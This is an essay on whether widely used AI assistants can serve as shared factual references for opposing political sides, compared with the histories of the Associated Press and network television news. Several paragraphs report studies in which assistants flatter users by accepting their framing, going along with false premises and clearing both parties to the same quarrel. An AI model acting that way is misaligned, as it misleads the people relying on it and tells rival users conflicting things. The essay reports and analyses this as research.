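# Shared AI assistants as a common source of facts or a focus of political conflict

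## What makes a source a common reference or a conflict point

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer questions in ordinary language, and many people now use them to look up facts. *ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that roughly a tenth of the world's adults used ChatGPT in 2025, and that information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of its use in the year to July 2025. A few companies make the leading assistants, so people who disagree about politics often put their questions to the same one. That assistant could become a shared source of facts for them or another subject of political conflict.

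In January 2026, Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on X, was to some extent both a common reference and a conflict point. Jonathan Ross, an agent of the US immigration agency ICE, had shot and killed Renee Good in her SUV in Minneapolis. People on X who had access to the same video disagreed over whether she had driven at him, and some of them asked Grok. According to the writer Dylan Matthews in *Pro-social media*, Grok answered one user that Good had not tried to run Ross over and another that lethal force was not justified, and many conservatives in the thread disliked these replies. Matthews reports that the Claude, GPT and Gemini models of the time gave similar replies with a few more caveats. He adds that people who ask an assistant will not necessarily defer to it.

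### Four conditions

A common reference is a source that people on opposing sides accept as settling a question of fact, with each side knowing that the other accepts it. A conflict point is a source that opposing groups try to control, discredit or replace because so many people rely on it. Four conditions, which people often confuse, affect whether an assistant can settle a dispute well: it gives both sides the same answer, the answer is accurate, people on both sides accept it, and each side knows that the other accepts it.

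Two people in a dispute seldom ask an assistant the same question, so it is hard for them to get the same answer. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) tested models on questions about German parties that contained a false premise. One question asked whether voters resented the AfD's opposition to permanent border controls inside the EU, though the party supports them. GPT-4o went along with the false premise in 41.4% of its answers and rejected it in 38.1%. The rest were too vague to classify. Ignorance explains only part of this, since the model confirmed the parties' true positions 89.5% of the time when asked directly. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and later models may do better, but a partisan's wording can still bias the answer.

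An assistant can even side with both parties to the same dispute. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave each quarrel to four assistants twice, once from each party's point of view. DeepSeek's consumer chatbot cleared both parties in 43% of cases. This figure does not carry over to questions of fact, because the quarrels were about conduct and the assistants had to reply with only a verdict.

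People can also mistakenly believe that they agree. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that takes "equality" to mean formal equality for one user and equality of opportunity for another. Both users keep using the word and think they agree.

People don't always accept an accurate source. Matthews thinks Grok interpreted the Minneapolis video correctly and that footage released later confirms this, but many readers disliked the answer. Both sides can also accept a source that is wrong, and so settle their dispute by agreeing on something false.

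### Common knowledge

Knowing that the other side accepts a source matters because it is part of what philosophers and game theorists call common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who each know that their instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, and each student may think that nobody else knows. Once a student says it aloud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In symbols, let K¹(A) mean that everyone in the group knows A, and Kᵐ(A) that everyone knows Kᵐ⁻¹(A). Then A is common knowledge when Kᵐ(A) holds for every m.

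An announcement can change what people do even if it tells them nothing new. Suppose two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces. Each sees the other's face but not their own, so both already know that someone is messy. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy ones have wiped their faces. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy diner then reasons that if the other were the only messy one, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped their own at the first ring. So at the second ring both wipe their faces. Without the announcement, neither could have worked out that their own face was messy.

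The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of the idea in *Convention* (1969). Nobody can hold infinitely many beliefs, so Lewis looked for a finite basis for the chain. A public announcement is the typical example. Everyone knows about the announcement, and anyone who knows about it can infer both that everyone else does too and that the fact in question holds. If people also share standards of reasoning and know that they do, the whole chain about that fact follows. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what people hold in this way need not be true.

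Some philosophers doubt that people ever have the full chain. In Lederman's example, two players look at a sailboat whose mast is plainly taller than 100 centimetres. Each can judge the height only to within a margin of error, allows for the other's margin, and allows for the other's allowance. Far enough along, the chain no longer rules out a height under 100 centimetres. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (2025) defends Lewis's account against this argument. Everyday disputes probably don't require the full chain. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026) follows the psychologist Herbert Clark in using "common ground" to mean a shared basis from which people can infer a shortened version of the chain.

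The political scientist Michael Chwe applied the idea of common knowledge to public life in *Rational Ritual* (2001), and summarised it in an article published by Farrell (2015), *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?* Someone who will join a march only if a million others do needs to know about the march, know that the others know about it, and know that they know others know. Chwe cites a study in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico, where Arias (2018), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, tried to separate the persuasive effect of a programme from the effect of knowing that others had heard it. A soap opera against violence toward women had no significant effect on people who heard it at home on a CD player, but it did have an effect when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings.

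A private conversation with an assistant is like the CD player, because two people can get the same correct answer on their own phones without either learning that the other has it. Grok's replies on X are closer to the loudspeaker, because the people arguing and everyone following them see the same answer and can tell that the others see it. They still don't learn whether the other side accepts the answer.

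A publicly accepted answer can end a dispute without anyone to enforce it. *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) had people play Hawk/Dove, a game in which each of two players either insists or yields. In a typical version, both get 1 if both yield, and both lose 1 if both insist. If only one insists, that player gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore wants to be the one who insists, but also wants to avoid a clash. A third party's message pointing to one outcome tended to produce that outcome, even though it changed no payoffs and even when an openly random device had picked the message. A human messenger had significantly more influence than the device only after winning the role on merit. *The Expressive Power of Adjudication* extends the argument to tribunals that cannot punish anyone, holding that their rulings can still resolve conflict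 by clarifying ambiguous facts and that the adjudicator's impartiality plays a part in this.

Political arguments fit the game only partly. McAdams and Nadler note that the game no longer involves coordination if a player values the prize so highly that they would rather fight than yield. A partisan who gains followers by keeping an argument going may be such a player, and then a credible answer will not end the argument.

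### Default and personalised assistants

A default assistant is an AI assistant as most people use it, with the maker's settings and no tailoring to the user. The maker first trains a language model on a very large amount of text. Matthews argues that companies use such similar text that their models converge on one view of the world. The maker then trains the model further on which answers people prefer, which shapes its manner and can favour replies that agree with the user. In the consumer product, the maker may also add general instructions, safety mechanisms, and rules for choosing which version of the model answers a question.

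Those additions seem to matter a good deal. Klem and Peters compared four consumer chatbots with the same companies' models accessed through the programming interface that software developers use. They looked for what they call social sycophancy, such as softening deserved criticism or accepting the user's framing of events. ChatGPT showed it in 81.6% of cases in the consumer product and 63.6% through the programming interface, and Claude in 63.8% and 45.4%. Gemini's rate was about ten points higher in the consumer product, while DeepSeek's was lower. Klem and Peters could not tell from this design which addition caused the difference, but tests of the bare model may give inaccurate results for the assistant that the public uses.

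Personalisation means changing an answer according to what the system knows or infers about the user. According to *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026), the usual method is to give the model information about the user along with the question. This information can come from standing instructions the user has written, or from memory, which carries information from earlier conversations into later answers. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested both methods in ChatGPT with invented users of different political leanings. The answers differed in reasoning and vocabulary even when they covered the same topics.

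Banyas and colleagues measured how much the facts themselves change when the profile attached to a request changes. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, making each request 100 times with a different American profile each time. The average similarity between answers was 0.8555, where 1 means identical in meaning. Similarity was highest for the US trade deficit (0.9245) and lowest for housing costs (0.8208).

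Some of that variation is chance, so the researchers also asked each model one question 100 times with a single profile. Twenty of the 25 models varied more across profiles than across these repeats. This baseline is weak because it covers only one topic and one profile, and when the researchers instead compared which organisations and other named entities the answers mentioned, only 14 models varied more across profiles than across repeats. The models mostly changed their emphasis. Asked whether the US–Mexico border is secure, Qwen3-Max opened with enforcement for one group of profiles (average age 39) and with geography for another (average age 21). Neither opening is false, but two people who compared answers would find that they had started from different facts.

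### Why reach invites conflict

The more people a source informs, the more there is to gain from controlling or discrediting it. Advertising is a commercial example. Nyhan (2005) recounts Chwe's argument that people like cars, sneakers and beer partly because others do, so the makers of these products pay extra for slots on popular shows, where viewers know that others are watching.

Bribes paid in Peru in the 1990s show how much political control of a source can be worth. Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret-police chief under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, politicians and broadcasters and kept the receipts. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses them to compare what each was worth to him. The owner of a television channel typically got about 100 times as much as a politician. Channel 4, which had the largest audience, took $1.5 million a month, while a majority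 in Congress cost less than $300,000 a month in total. One cable channel, with only tens of thousands of viewers, got no bribe. Montesinos also dismissed the newspaper *El Comercio*, which had a print run of 80,000. "What worries me is Channel 4," he said, because it reached 2 million people.

Montesinos also used tabloids, most of them under his control, to run hundreds of stories smearing journalists who investigated the government. When the majority owner of Channel 2 aired damaging reports, the Interior Ministry stripped him of his citizenship, and a compliant judge gave control of the channel to minority shareholders who answered to Montesinos.

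Audience size explains only part of the price Montesinos paid for television channels. McMillan and Zoido point out that he could choose among many corruptible politicians but had to buy every widely watched channel, since one holdout could expose him, and this let each owner bargain hard. They also argue that citizens who suspect their government of wrongdoing will not act alone, but after a broadcast each of them knows that the others have seen the proof. In September 2000 the small cable channel repeatedly showed a video of Montesinos bribing a congressman. The larger channels followed, and the government fell. If this reasoning is right, an assistant that answers in private should be worth less per user than a television channel to someone who wants to control it. It may still be worth a great deal for its ability to persuade people individually.

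A source can be a common reference on one question and a conflict point on another. In the Minneapolis thread, one user asked whether Good had tried to run Ross over, and another asked whether Ross was justified in shooting. People on both sides could in principle accept an assistant's reading of the video and still fight over its opinion on the shooting, which depends on law and moral judgement. Attacks on a source are therefore poor evidence that people have stopped relying on it, especially since few would bother to discredit a source that nobody believed.

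### Joint acceptance: an illustration

Average trust in a source is a poor guide to whether it can settle disputes. In an invented example, two political groups of equal size have an average acceptance rate of 55% for an assistant's answers. If the rate is 55% in each group, the chance that two people drawn at random, one from each group, both accept the source is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the average is still 55%, but the chance falls to 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. In general, acceptance rates of m + d and m − d give a chance of m² − d², so for a given average, any gap between the groups lowers the chance that both people accept the source.

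If personalisation makes the two people's answers match only some of the time, these figures have to be multiplied by that share as well. With answers that match 70% of the time, 30% becomes 21% and 24% becomes 17%. But personalisation might also lead people who distrust the assistant to accept more of its answers. If it raised acceptance in the sceptical group from 30% to 60% and left the other group at 80%, both people would accept their answers 48% of the time. They would then accept matching answers more often than the default assistant's 24%, as long as their answers matched more than half the time.

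The multiplication assumes that each person's acceptance is independent of the other's and of whether the answers match. Real pairs will often violate these assumptions. People tend to argue with friends and colleagues who resemble them, which raises the share of pairs in which both accept the source. With acceptance at 55% in both groups, that share could be anywhere from 10% to 55%, depending on who argues with whom. Flattery would be a more serious problem for the estimate, since people might accept the assistant most readily when it told each of them something different. All these figures are also upper limits on common reference, because they count pairs in which both people accept the source, whether or not either knows that the other does.

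## Wire services: one report for rival newspapers, from 1846

A wire service, or news agency, gathers news once and sells the same report to many newspapers and broadcasters. The Associated Press (AP) dates itself from 1846, when five rival New York papers split the cost of getting news of the Mexican War north faster than the mail. The owner of one had beaten the owner of another in the street ten years earlier. Some historians date AP from the first written agreements a few years later. AP is still a non-profit cooperative owned by its American members, while Reuters, which began in London in 1851, is part of a commercial company.

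The arrangement gives people who disagree the same facts without requiring them to trust a common supplier. In the 1850s, Democrats and Republicans read the same dispatches in their own parties' papers. Each paper printed its own opinions on other pages.

### Why the copy was neutral

A dispatch that praised one party would have been useless to half of AP's customers. Lawrence Gobright, AP's Washington correspondent, told a House committee in 1862 that his business was "to communicate facts" and that his instructions allowed no comment on them. He explained that his dispatches went to papers of all politics, whose editors could add their own comments.

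James Carey generalised this in *Technology and Ideology* (1983), arguing that the telegraph undercut partisan journalism because a wire service needed news that papers of any party could use. Telegraph companies also charged by the word, which favoured short, plain sentences, and a story for readers from Maine to California had to avoid local idiom. Donald Shaw's *News Bias and the Telegraph* (1967) offers some support. Shaw found that bias in Wisconsin dailies' coverage of presidential campaigns fell sharply between 1880 and 1884, just as the papers began to use much more wire copy.

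The economists Matthew Gentzkow, Edward Glaeser and Claudia Goldin give a different explanation in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (2004) that doesn't depend on wire services. A newspaper can earn money from a party that wants favourable coverage or from readers who want information. The party's support is worth roughly the same however many copies the paper sells, but income from readers and advertisers grows with circulation. Cheaper newsprint, faster presses and bigger cities made circulation more valuable after 1870, so slanting the news lost a paper more income than before. The share of urban dailies that called themselves independent rose from 11% in 1870 to 62% in 1920. Because a paper could call itself independent and still slant its news, the economists also compared coverage of two scandals, Crédit Mobilier in the 1870s and Teapot Dome in the 1920s. The later coverage was much less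 biased and used less charged language.

The historian Michael Schudson doubts that economics explains objectivity at all. In *Discovering the News* (1978), he pointed out that AP had been sending out neutral copy for decades while leading newspapers still competed on crusades and good stories. He dated objectivity as a professional ideal to the years after the First World War, when reporters had learned from propaganda and the new trade of public relations that other people could manufacture facts. In *The Objectivity Norm in American Journalism* (2001), he added that a practice can be profitable without anyone treating it as a moral duty, so profit does not explain why editors wrote objectivity into codes of ethics in the 1920s.

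These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different things. Carey's fits wire copy best, the economists' fits newspapers as businesses, and Schudson's fits what journalists believed about their work. Carey's is the most relevant to a source that wants customers on both sides. If he is right, the market rewarded copy that no customer objected to, and such copy can be wrong or leave out a great deal. David Mindich's *Just the Facts* (1998) describes how newspapers of the 1890s gave "balanced" accounts of lynchings that repeated the mob's accusations against the victim, while the journalist Ida B. Wells was showing that many of those accusations were false.

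### Attacks on AP, 1876 to 1919

By the 1870s AP and the telegraph company Western Union had exclusive dealings with each other, and a paper outside AP had trouble getting national news. The presidential election of 1876 showed how much that position could help a politician. Samuel Tilden, the Democrat, won the popular vote and was one electoral vote short of victory, with 20 votes in dispute. A commission that split on party lines gave all 20 to Rutherford B. Hayes.

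William Henry Smith, who ran the Western Associated Press, was an old friend of Hayes and had promoted his candidacy. Critics called AP the "Hayessociated Press". Democrats accused it of slanting its dispatches toward Hayes, and accused Western Union of letting Smith's side see Democrats' private telegrams. Tim Wu repeats both charges in *The Master Switch* (2010). The evidence for Smith's partisanship is good, since he advised Hayes by letter throughout and Hayes later made him collector of customs at Chicago. It is less clear how much his partisanship changed the news, and the commission would probably have voted the same way whatever the papers printed.

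The novelist Upton Sinclair attacked AP from the left. His self-published book *The Brass Check* (1919) takes its title from the token that a customer bought in a brothel, and compares journalists to the women who worked there. Sinclair had gone to Colorado during the coal strike of 1914. He concluded that the governor had misled President Wilson about what the state legislature had done to settle the strike, and offered the story to AP, which refused it. Sinclair thought AP refused because the publishers of large newspapers held most of the power among its owners, and they were businessmen who disliked strikes. He dared AP to sue him, but it did not.

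Sinclair's complaint points to a weakness in the market argument, though he had a stake in the matter and one refused story proves little. A wire service that sells to both Democratic and Republican papers has a reason to treat both parties fairly, but that reason doesn't extend to striking miners, who owned no newspapers.

### The antitrust case

The most consequential attack came from a publisher who could not get AP's news. Marshall Field III started the *Chicago Sun* in 1941 to compete with Robert McCormick's *Chicago Tribune*, an AP member. Under AP's by-laws, an applicant whose local competitor objected needed a majority vote of the members and had to make a payment, which for a new morning paper came to more than $400,000 in Chicago and more than $1.4 million in New York. The by-laws also barred members from passing their news to outsiders. McCormick objected, the members turned Field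 down, and in 1942 the federal government sued AP under the Sherman Antitrust Act.

Judge Learned Hand wrote the opinion for a divided three-judge court in 1943. AP argued that it had no monopoly, because papers could buy from its competitors United Press and the International News Service. Hand replied that news reports are not interchangeable. Any account of an event is somebody's selection from endless detail, so a reader with only one account, even a good one, lacks something a second would supply. He tied this to the First Amendment, which he wrote presupposes that "right conclusions are more likely to be gathered out of a multitude of tongues" than through any authoritative selection. "We have staked upon it our all," he wrote, though he conceded that many people would always think this folly.

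The Supreme Court upheld the decision by five votes to three in June 1945. Justice Hugo Black's opinion held that freedom of the press gave publishers no right to combine to keep news from others. The Court upheld an order that AP stop enforcing the disputed by-laws, and that any new rules bar members from considering whether an applicant competed with them. AP also had to stop enforcing its ban on passing news to outsiders for as long as the restrictions on membership lasted. The Court left AP intact and did not order it to sell to everyone. Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, saw the ruling as the beginning of government supervision of the press. AP rewrote its by-laws that year and admitted the *Sun*.

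Hand wanted readers to have many sources, but the order gave more newspapers the same one. Each paper could now carry AP alongside other services, so a reader might well see more accounts than before, but AP's report became more common across the country. Hand evidently thought that competition between papers mattered more than this, and he may have been right. So a critic of a single dominant source can't simply cite him to argue that fewer people should use it.

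### Counting votes and calling races

AP has reported presidential results since 1848. The United States has no national body that publishes a total on election night, and states can take weeks to certify theirs. In recent elections AP has worked roughly as follows:

1. Before the election, its staff study each state's past results, recount law and rules on the order in which officials count mail and in-person ballots.
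2. On the night, some 4,000 local freelancers collect totals from county offices and phone them in. Other staff take figures from official websites and data feeds.
3. Clerks and software look for anomalies, such as a county with more votes than its turnout could explain, and query them before AP publishes the figures.
4. Analysts assigned to each state estimate how many ballots remain, of what kind and from which counties. They also use VoteCast, a large survey of voters that AP introduced in 2018.
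5. AP declares a winner once its analysts conclude that the trailing candidates cannot catch up. It may do so as the last polls close in a lopsided race, and it generally holds back if the margin is under half a percentage point and a recount is possible.

The fifth step is mostly arithmetic. If a candidate in a two-way race leads by L votes with R ballots left, the opponent needs a share of (1 + L/R)/2 of those ballots to tie. In an invented example, if the lead is 60,000 and 200,000 ballots are left, the opponent needs 65% of them. If those ballots come from counties where the opponent has been getting 52%, the race is over. The hard part is estimating R and knowing which way the late ballots lean.

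Outlets with very different audiences use AP's election results. NPR and PBS have relied on AP's calls, and Fox News has used AP's count and survey while making its own calls. When the newspaper chain Gannett dropped AP's news stories in 2024 to save money, it kept the election results. AP puts the accuracy of its 2020 calls at 99.9% overall and 100% for president and Congress. It helps that a call concerns a number and that an official count confirms or refutes it within weeks, since little else in political news gets checked so fast.

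AP sometimes makes mistakes. On election night in 2000, it joined the television networks in calling Florida for Al Gore, then withdrew the call. Early the next morning, the networks called the state, and with it the presidency, for George W. Bush. AP did not, and the Florida result was so close that litigation over it lasted five weeks.

AP's accurate reporting in 2020 did not bring agreement that the presidential election had been legitimate. AP declared Joe Biden the winner on 7 November, and every state's certified result agreed with its calls. Donald Trump rejected the outcome, and in August 2023 a CNN poll found that 69% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents thought Biden's win was not legitimate. Most of them believed that the votes themselves were fraudulent, not that AP had added them up wrongly, and counting votes cannot disprove fraud. Outlets on both sides had carried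 the same number, but it settled only what the officials had counted.

### The "Gulf of America" dispute

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed an order renaming the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. AP said it would keep the old name while acknowledging the new one, because it sells to customers around the world, who know the gulf by its old name. It did adopt Trump's other change, from Denali back to Mount McKinley, since the mountain lies wholly within the United States. According to *The Associated Press v. Budowich*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, White House officials told AP on 11 February that its reporters would lose access.

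The White House cared about AP's wording because AP's *Stylebook* sets usage for much of the American press. Taylor Budowich, then a deputy chief of staff, accused AP of "weaponizing language through their stylebook". A later D.C. Circuit opinion (2025) in the case describes adopting new names as at least partly a political choice. This seems partly right, because a reporter can leave opinions out of a dispatch but still has to call the gulf something, and no neutral name is left once two sides have each adopted their own.

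AP sued that February, and the case has gone back and forth:

- On 8 April 2025 a federal judge, Trevor McFadden, ordered the White House to restore AP's full access on First Amendment grounds, as the Associated Press reported in *AP wins reinstatement to White House events* (2025). The order took effect on 14 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Rules Trump Can Exclude Journalists From Oval Office*. The White House then ended the guaranteed place that wire services had held in the press pool, the small group that covers the president in tight spaces for everyone else. This cost Reuters and Bloomberg their places as well.
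- On 6 June a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025), voted 2–1 to let the White House exclude AP from the Oval Office and other restricted spaces while the appeal went on. The larger East Room stayed open to AP.
- On 22 July, in the D.C. Circuit's *Order (July 22, 2025)*, the full court took up AP's request to reverse the panel. It declined to lift the restrictions, as KSL's *Appeals court will not lift limits on AP access to White House* reported. The court scheduled argument on the appeal itself for 24 November 2025, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2025) filed a brief for AP together with the White House Correspondents' Association and 46 news organisations.

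Trump responded to the June ruling with a credibility attack, a public claim of bias meant to lower trust in a source. In a post quoted in The Hill's *Trump hails court ruling allowing White House to restrict AP access*, he wrote that AP had "refused to state the facts or the Truth" and called it fake news.

In September 2026 the White House went further and barred CNN, MS NOW and Politico from its grounds. On 13 October a federal judge ruled that, at least until a full trial, the president cannot ban news organisations because he dislikes their coverage, as Folkenflik (2026) reports in *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House — for now*. Schroeder (2026) reports in *Testing the Legal Limits of Press Access* that after a judge temporarily restored the three outlets' access, the administration applied pressure in another way, by restricting pool coverage on trips outside Washington.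 The October ruling concerns a wider ban than the one on AP, and a single trial judge cannot overturn the appeals court's decision about the Oval Office.

### Trust in AP and Reuters by party

YouGov's *Trust in Media* (2025) asked 2,211 US citizens in May 2025, three months after the exclusion began, how trustworthy they found the news from many outlets. The table shows the answers for the two wire services and, for comparison, two newspapers. "Trust" and "distrust" each combine two answers, and some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

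| Outlet | Party | Trust | Neither | Distrust | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | Democrats | 60% | 19% | 4% | 17% |
| AP | Republicans | 24% | 23% | 32% | 21% |
| Reuters | Democrats | 49% | 20% | 5% | 26% |
| Reuters | Republicans | 20% | 26% | 19% | 34% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Democrats | 51% | 25% | 9% | 16% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Republicans | 33% | 26% | 22% | 19% |
| *New York Times* | Democrats | 59% | 20% | 7% | 14% |
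| *New York Times* | Republicans | 27% | 16% | 39% | 18% |

AP is less trusted across parties than its history would suggest. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2025* (2025) put AP's net trust, the share who trust an outlet minus the share who distrust it, at +56 among Democrats and −8 among Republicans. Republicans' average across all the outlets was −1, so they trusted AP less than a typical outlet. Reuters scored +1 among Republicans, which is effectively zero in a sample of about 630. A March 2025 Pew survey is consistent with the AP result. Of its 30 sources, only *Forbes* and the *Wall Street Journal* were more trusted than distrusted in both parties, according to an Associated Press (2025) story.

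A year later, trust had fallen for most outlets, and YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) found that only 10 of 48 had positive net trust among members of both parties. Reuters rose from +17 to +19 among all Americans, according to Roush's *WSJ, Reuters and FT see increase in trust* (2026), but a two-point change is within the margin of error.

### Does it help to be little known?

Wire services may keep whatever acceptance they have because most people hardly notice them. In the Pew survey described in *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources* (Shearer, Eddy and colleagues, 2025), 66% of adults had heard of AP, compared with 94% for CNN. People seldom distrust an outlet they don't know. In the survey, 58% of Republicans distrusted CNN, but only 6% distrusted the Tucker Carlson Network, which far fewer of them had heard of. On election night in 2020, Fox News and AP both called Arizona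 for Biden, Fox about three and a half hours earlier, and the Trump campaign's anger fell mainly on Fox. AP's obscurity may be one reason, but Fox also made the call first, and Trump's supporters were watching it.

The YouGov figures give the idea limited support. Reuters is less familiar than AP and fewer Republicans distrust it, but fewer trust it too. Multiplying the two parties' rates, as before, gives a chance of about 14% that a Democrat and a Republican both trust AP, compared with 10% for Reuters, 16% for the *New York Times* and 17% for the *Wall Street Journal*. The chance that neither distrusts the source is highest for Reuters, at 77%, followed by the *Journal* at 71%, AP at 65% and the *Times* at 57%. Obscurity seems to protect a source from objection, which is enough for a supplier whose name readers skip over but would not be enough for a source that people cite to each other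 in an argument.

Results for other outlets in the survey suggest that reputation matters more than familiarity. Among Republicans, 36% had no view of Al Jazeera, about the same share as for Reuters, yet 34% distrusted it and only 12% trusted it. The *Wall Street Journal* is well known and has positive net trust in both parties. Many of the outlets with positive net trust in both parties in 2026 cover business and finance, and Reuters may benefit from its association with those subjects. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of visibility, but an experiment could do so by showing people the same story with and without the agency's name.

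Being little known to the public also doesn't protect a wire service from people who understand what it does. A third of American adults in 2025 had not heard of AP, but the Democrats of 1876, the publisher of the *Chicago Sun* and the Trump White House all understood how many newsrooms depended on it, and each targeted it for that reason.

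## Broadcast news: a shared audience and its loss, from the 1950s

From the 1950s to the 1980s, Americans who watched national news mostly got it from three companies, NBC, CBS and ABC. Newspaper readers could go years without noticing that a story came from AP, but television viewers knew who was giving them the news and that much of the country was watching too. People who miss that period often remember it as a time when the country at least argued from the same facts. There is some evidence that television pulled American politics toward the centre, but much less that it made people better informed. The networks also left out a good deal that many viewers would have wanted to know.

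### Three networks

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, put most early stations on a frequency band with room for about three in a typical city. Most of these stations joined a network. The networks ran their newscasts at about the same hour, so people who turned on the television around dinner had little else to watch. The newscasts lasted only 15 minutes until September 1963, when CBS and NBC extended theirs to 30. ABC followed in 1967.

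Matthews, who likens AI assistants to the networks, quotes audience figures from Charles Ponce de Leon's history *That's the Way It Is*. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at the dinner hour were tuned to one of the three newscasts, and by the mid-1970s 75% were. The share of the whole country that watched was much smaller, since these figures count only sets in use. The combined audience fell from about 52 million a night in 1980 to about 20 million by the mid-2020s, though the population had grown by half.

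The programmes resembled each other because a network with only two rivals and a mass audience had little to gain by standing out. All three networks depended heavily on official sources, such as politicians, diplomats and spokesmen for large organisations. Ponce de Leon thinks this made the range of views among important people look narrow. In *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a study of Vietnam coverage, Daniel Hallin similarly found that television became more critical of the war mainly as officials began to disagree about it.

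The networks met two of the conditions for a common reference fairly well. People on opposing sides got nearly the same account, and they got it in public, much as the villagers in Oaxaca heard the soap opera over a loudspeaker.

### Did television reduce polarisation?

Democrats and Republicans in Congress were unusually close in the mid-twentieth century, but this alone is weak evidence that television had an effect. The Democratic Party of the time included many conservative segregationists from the South, so the parties would have overlapped whatever people watched.

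The uneven spread of television allows a better test. The FCC stopped granting new station licences from 1948 to 1952, so some counties got television years before others. *Media and Polarization* (Campante and Hojman, 2010) compared the two groups and found that members of Congress from counties with early television became less ideologically extreme relative to members from counties that got it late.

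Campante and Hojman describe two ways this could happen:

- **Less variety.** People who had chosen among many newspapers and local radio stations now watch a few similar channels. Their views move closer together, and the parties follow them. Because the candidates now differ less, some people see less reason to vote, so turnout falls.
- **Easier access.** Television asks less of its audience than a newspaper does, so it draws in people who had not followed politics. These new voters are mostly moderates, and the parties move toward them. Turnout rises.

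Turnout can help distinguish these explanations. It rose after television arrived in places where few people had used radio, and fell where radio was already common. The drop in polarisation was also smaller in poorer and less educated places, where easier access should have mattered most. Campante and Hojman conclude that the loss of variety explains most of the drop. Their results for radio in the 1920s and 1930s come from a weaker design but support the same conclusion, because exposure to radio was associated with lower polarisation only when the stations belonged to a network.

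The published version, *Media and polarization* (2013), keeps the main finding that television made representatives less extreme, and also reports that turnout fell. The paper is good evidence about politicians but weaker evidence about whether citizens agreed on facts, since a representative can move to the centre while voters remain confused or misinformed. Campante and Hojman also thought that radio and television had probably amplified changes that began elsewhere in society.

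Although television seems to have made representatives more moderate, it also seems to have made voters less informed. In *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow used the same staggered arrival of television and found that once people had it, they read fewer newspapers, listened to less radio and knew less about politics. He estimated that television accounts for between a quarter and a half of the decline in turnout since the 1950s. The effects were largest in midterm elections for Congress, which newspapers covered closely but television mostly ignored.

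Local news may have suffered too. Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson point out in *Media Competition and News Diets* that local papers sold their own reporting in a bundle with national news from wire services. Once television offered national news for free, the bundle was worth less and papers could afford less local reporting. Their data on American newspapers from 1944 to 1964 fit this account.

### What wider choice did

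Markus Prior's *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007) is the best-known account of what happened when the three-channel system ended. Prior argues that many people in the 1960s watched the news because nothing else was on, and picked up some politics by accident. Cable, and later the internet, let them watch entertainment at any hour. Those who preferred entertainment then learned less about politics and voted less, while those who liked news watched more of it and knew more. In Prior's surveys, taste for entertainment predicted political knowledge and turnout much better among people with cable or internet access than among those without either.

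This can polarise elections without changing anyone's mind. In a hypothetical electorate of 40 strong partisans and 60 moderates, 32 partisans and 36 moderates vote, so partisans make up 47% of voters. If 12 of those 36 moderates stop following the news and stay at home, the partisans' share rises to 57%.

Prior and Gentzkow disagree about whether early television informed people who cared little for politics. Both could be right, since Prior is writing about people who had never read much political news and Gentzkow about the loss of newspapers among those who had. Campante and Hojman also disagree with Prior, because they think television mainly affected what people believed rather than who voted. They add that Prior's mechanism works under a winner-take-all system like America's, while their model gives the opposite result under proportional representation.

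Cable also made it profitable for a channel to be different, because one with dozens of competitors can survive on a small, loyal audience. Fox News, which began in 1996, found a conservative one. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, measured its influence using differences in Fox's channel number across local cable systems. People watch a channel more when its number is low. Fox's number is unrelated to the local demographics that predict viewing and voting, or to how much Fox the area's satellite customers watch, so it is somewhat as if it had been assigned at random. Among people induced by the channel's position to watch 2.5 more minutes of Fox a week, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 points.

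Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of voters who choose their channels and whose views shift as they watch. In the model, Fox added 0.46 points to the Republican vote share in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008, according to The Emory Wheel, a student newspaper at Martin's university. The 2000 figure is close to what Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan found in an earlier study of towns that got Fox before 2000. The later figures depend much more on the model's assumptions. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Yurukoglu said the effects were larger than he and Martin had expected. He also called the rise in polarisation among the public "fairly modest" and said it was much smaller than the rise in Congress. Cable news can therefore swing a close election without being the main reason Congress is so divided.

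David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the effect on beliefs more directly in *The manifold effects of partisan media on viewers' beliefs and attitudes* (2022). In September 2020 they offered a random group of regular Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week over four weeks, and quizzed them to check that they did. Compared with Fox viewers who got no offer, the group became about 5 points more likely to believe that some people have long-lasting Covid symptoms, and about 10 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden's supporters were happy when police officers were shot. They also came to think that Fox would hide bad news about Donald Trump.

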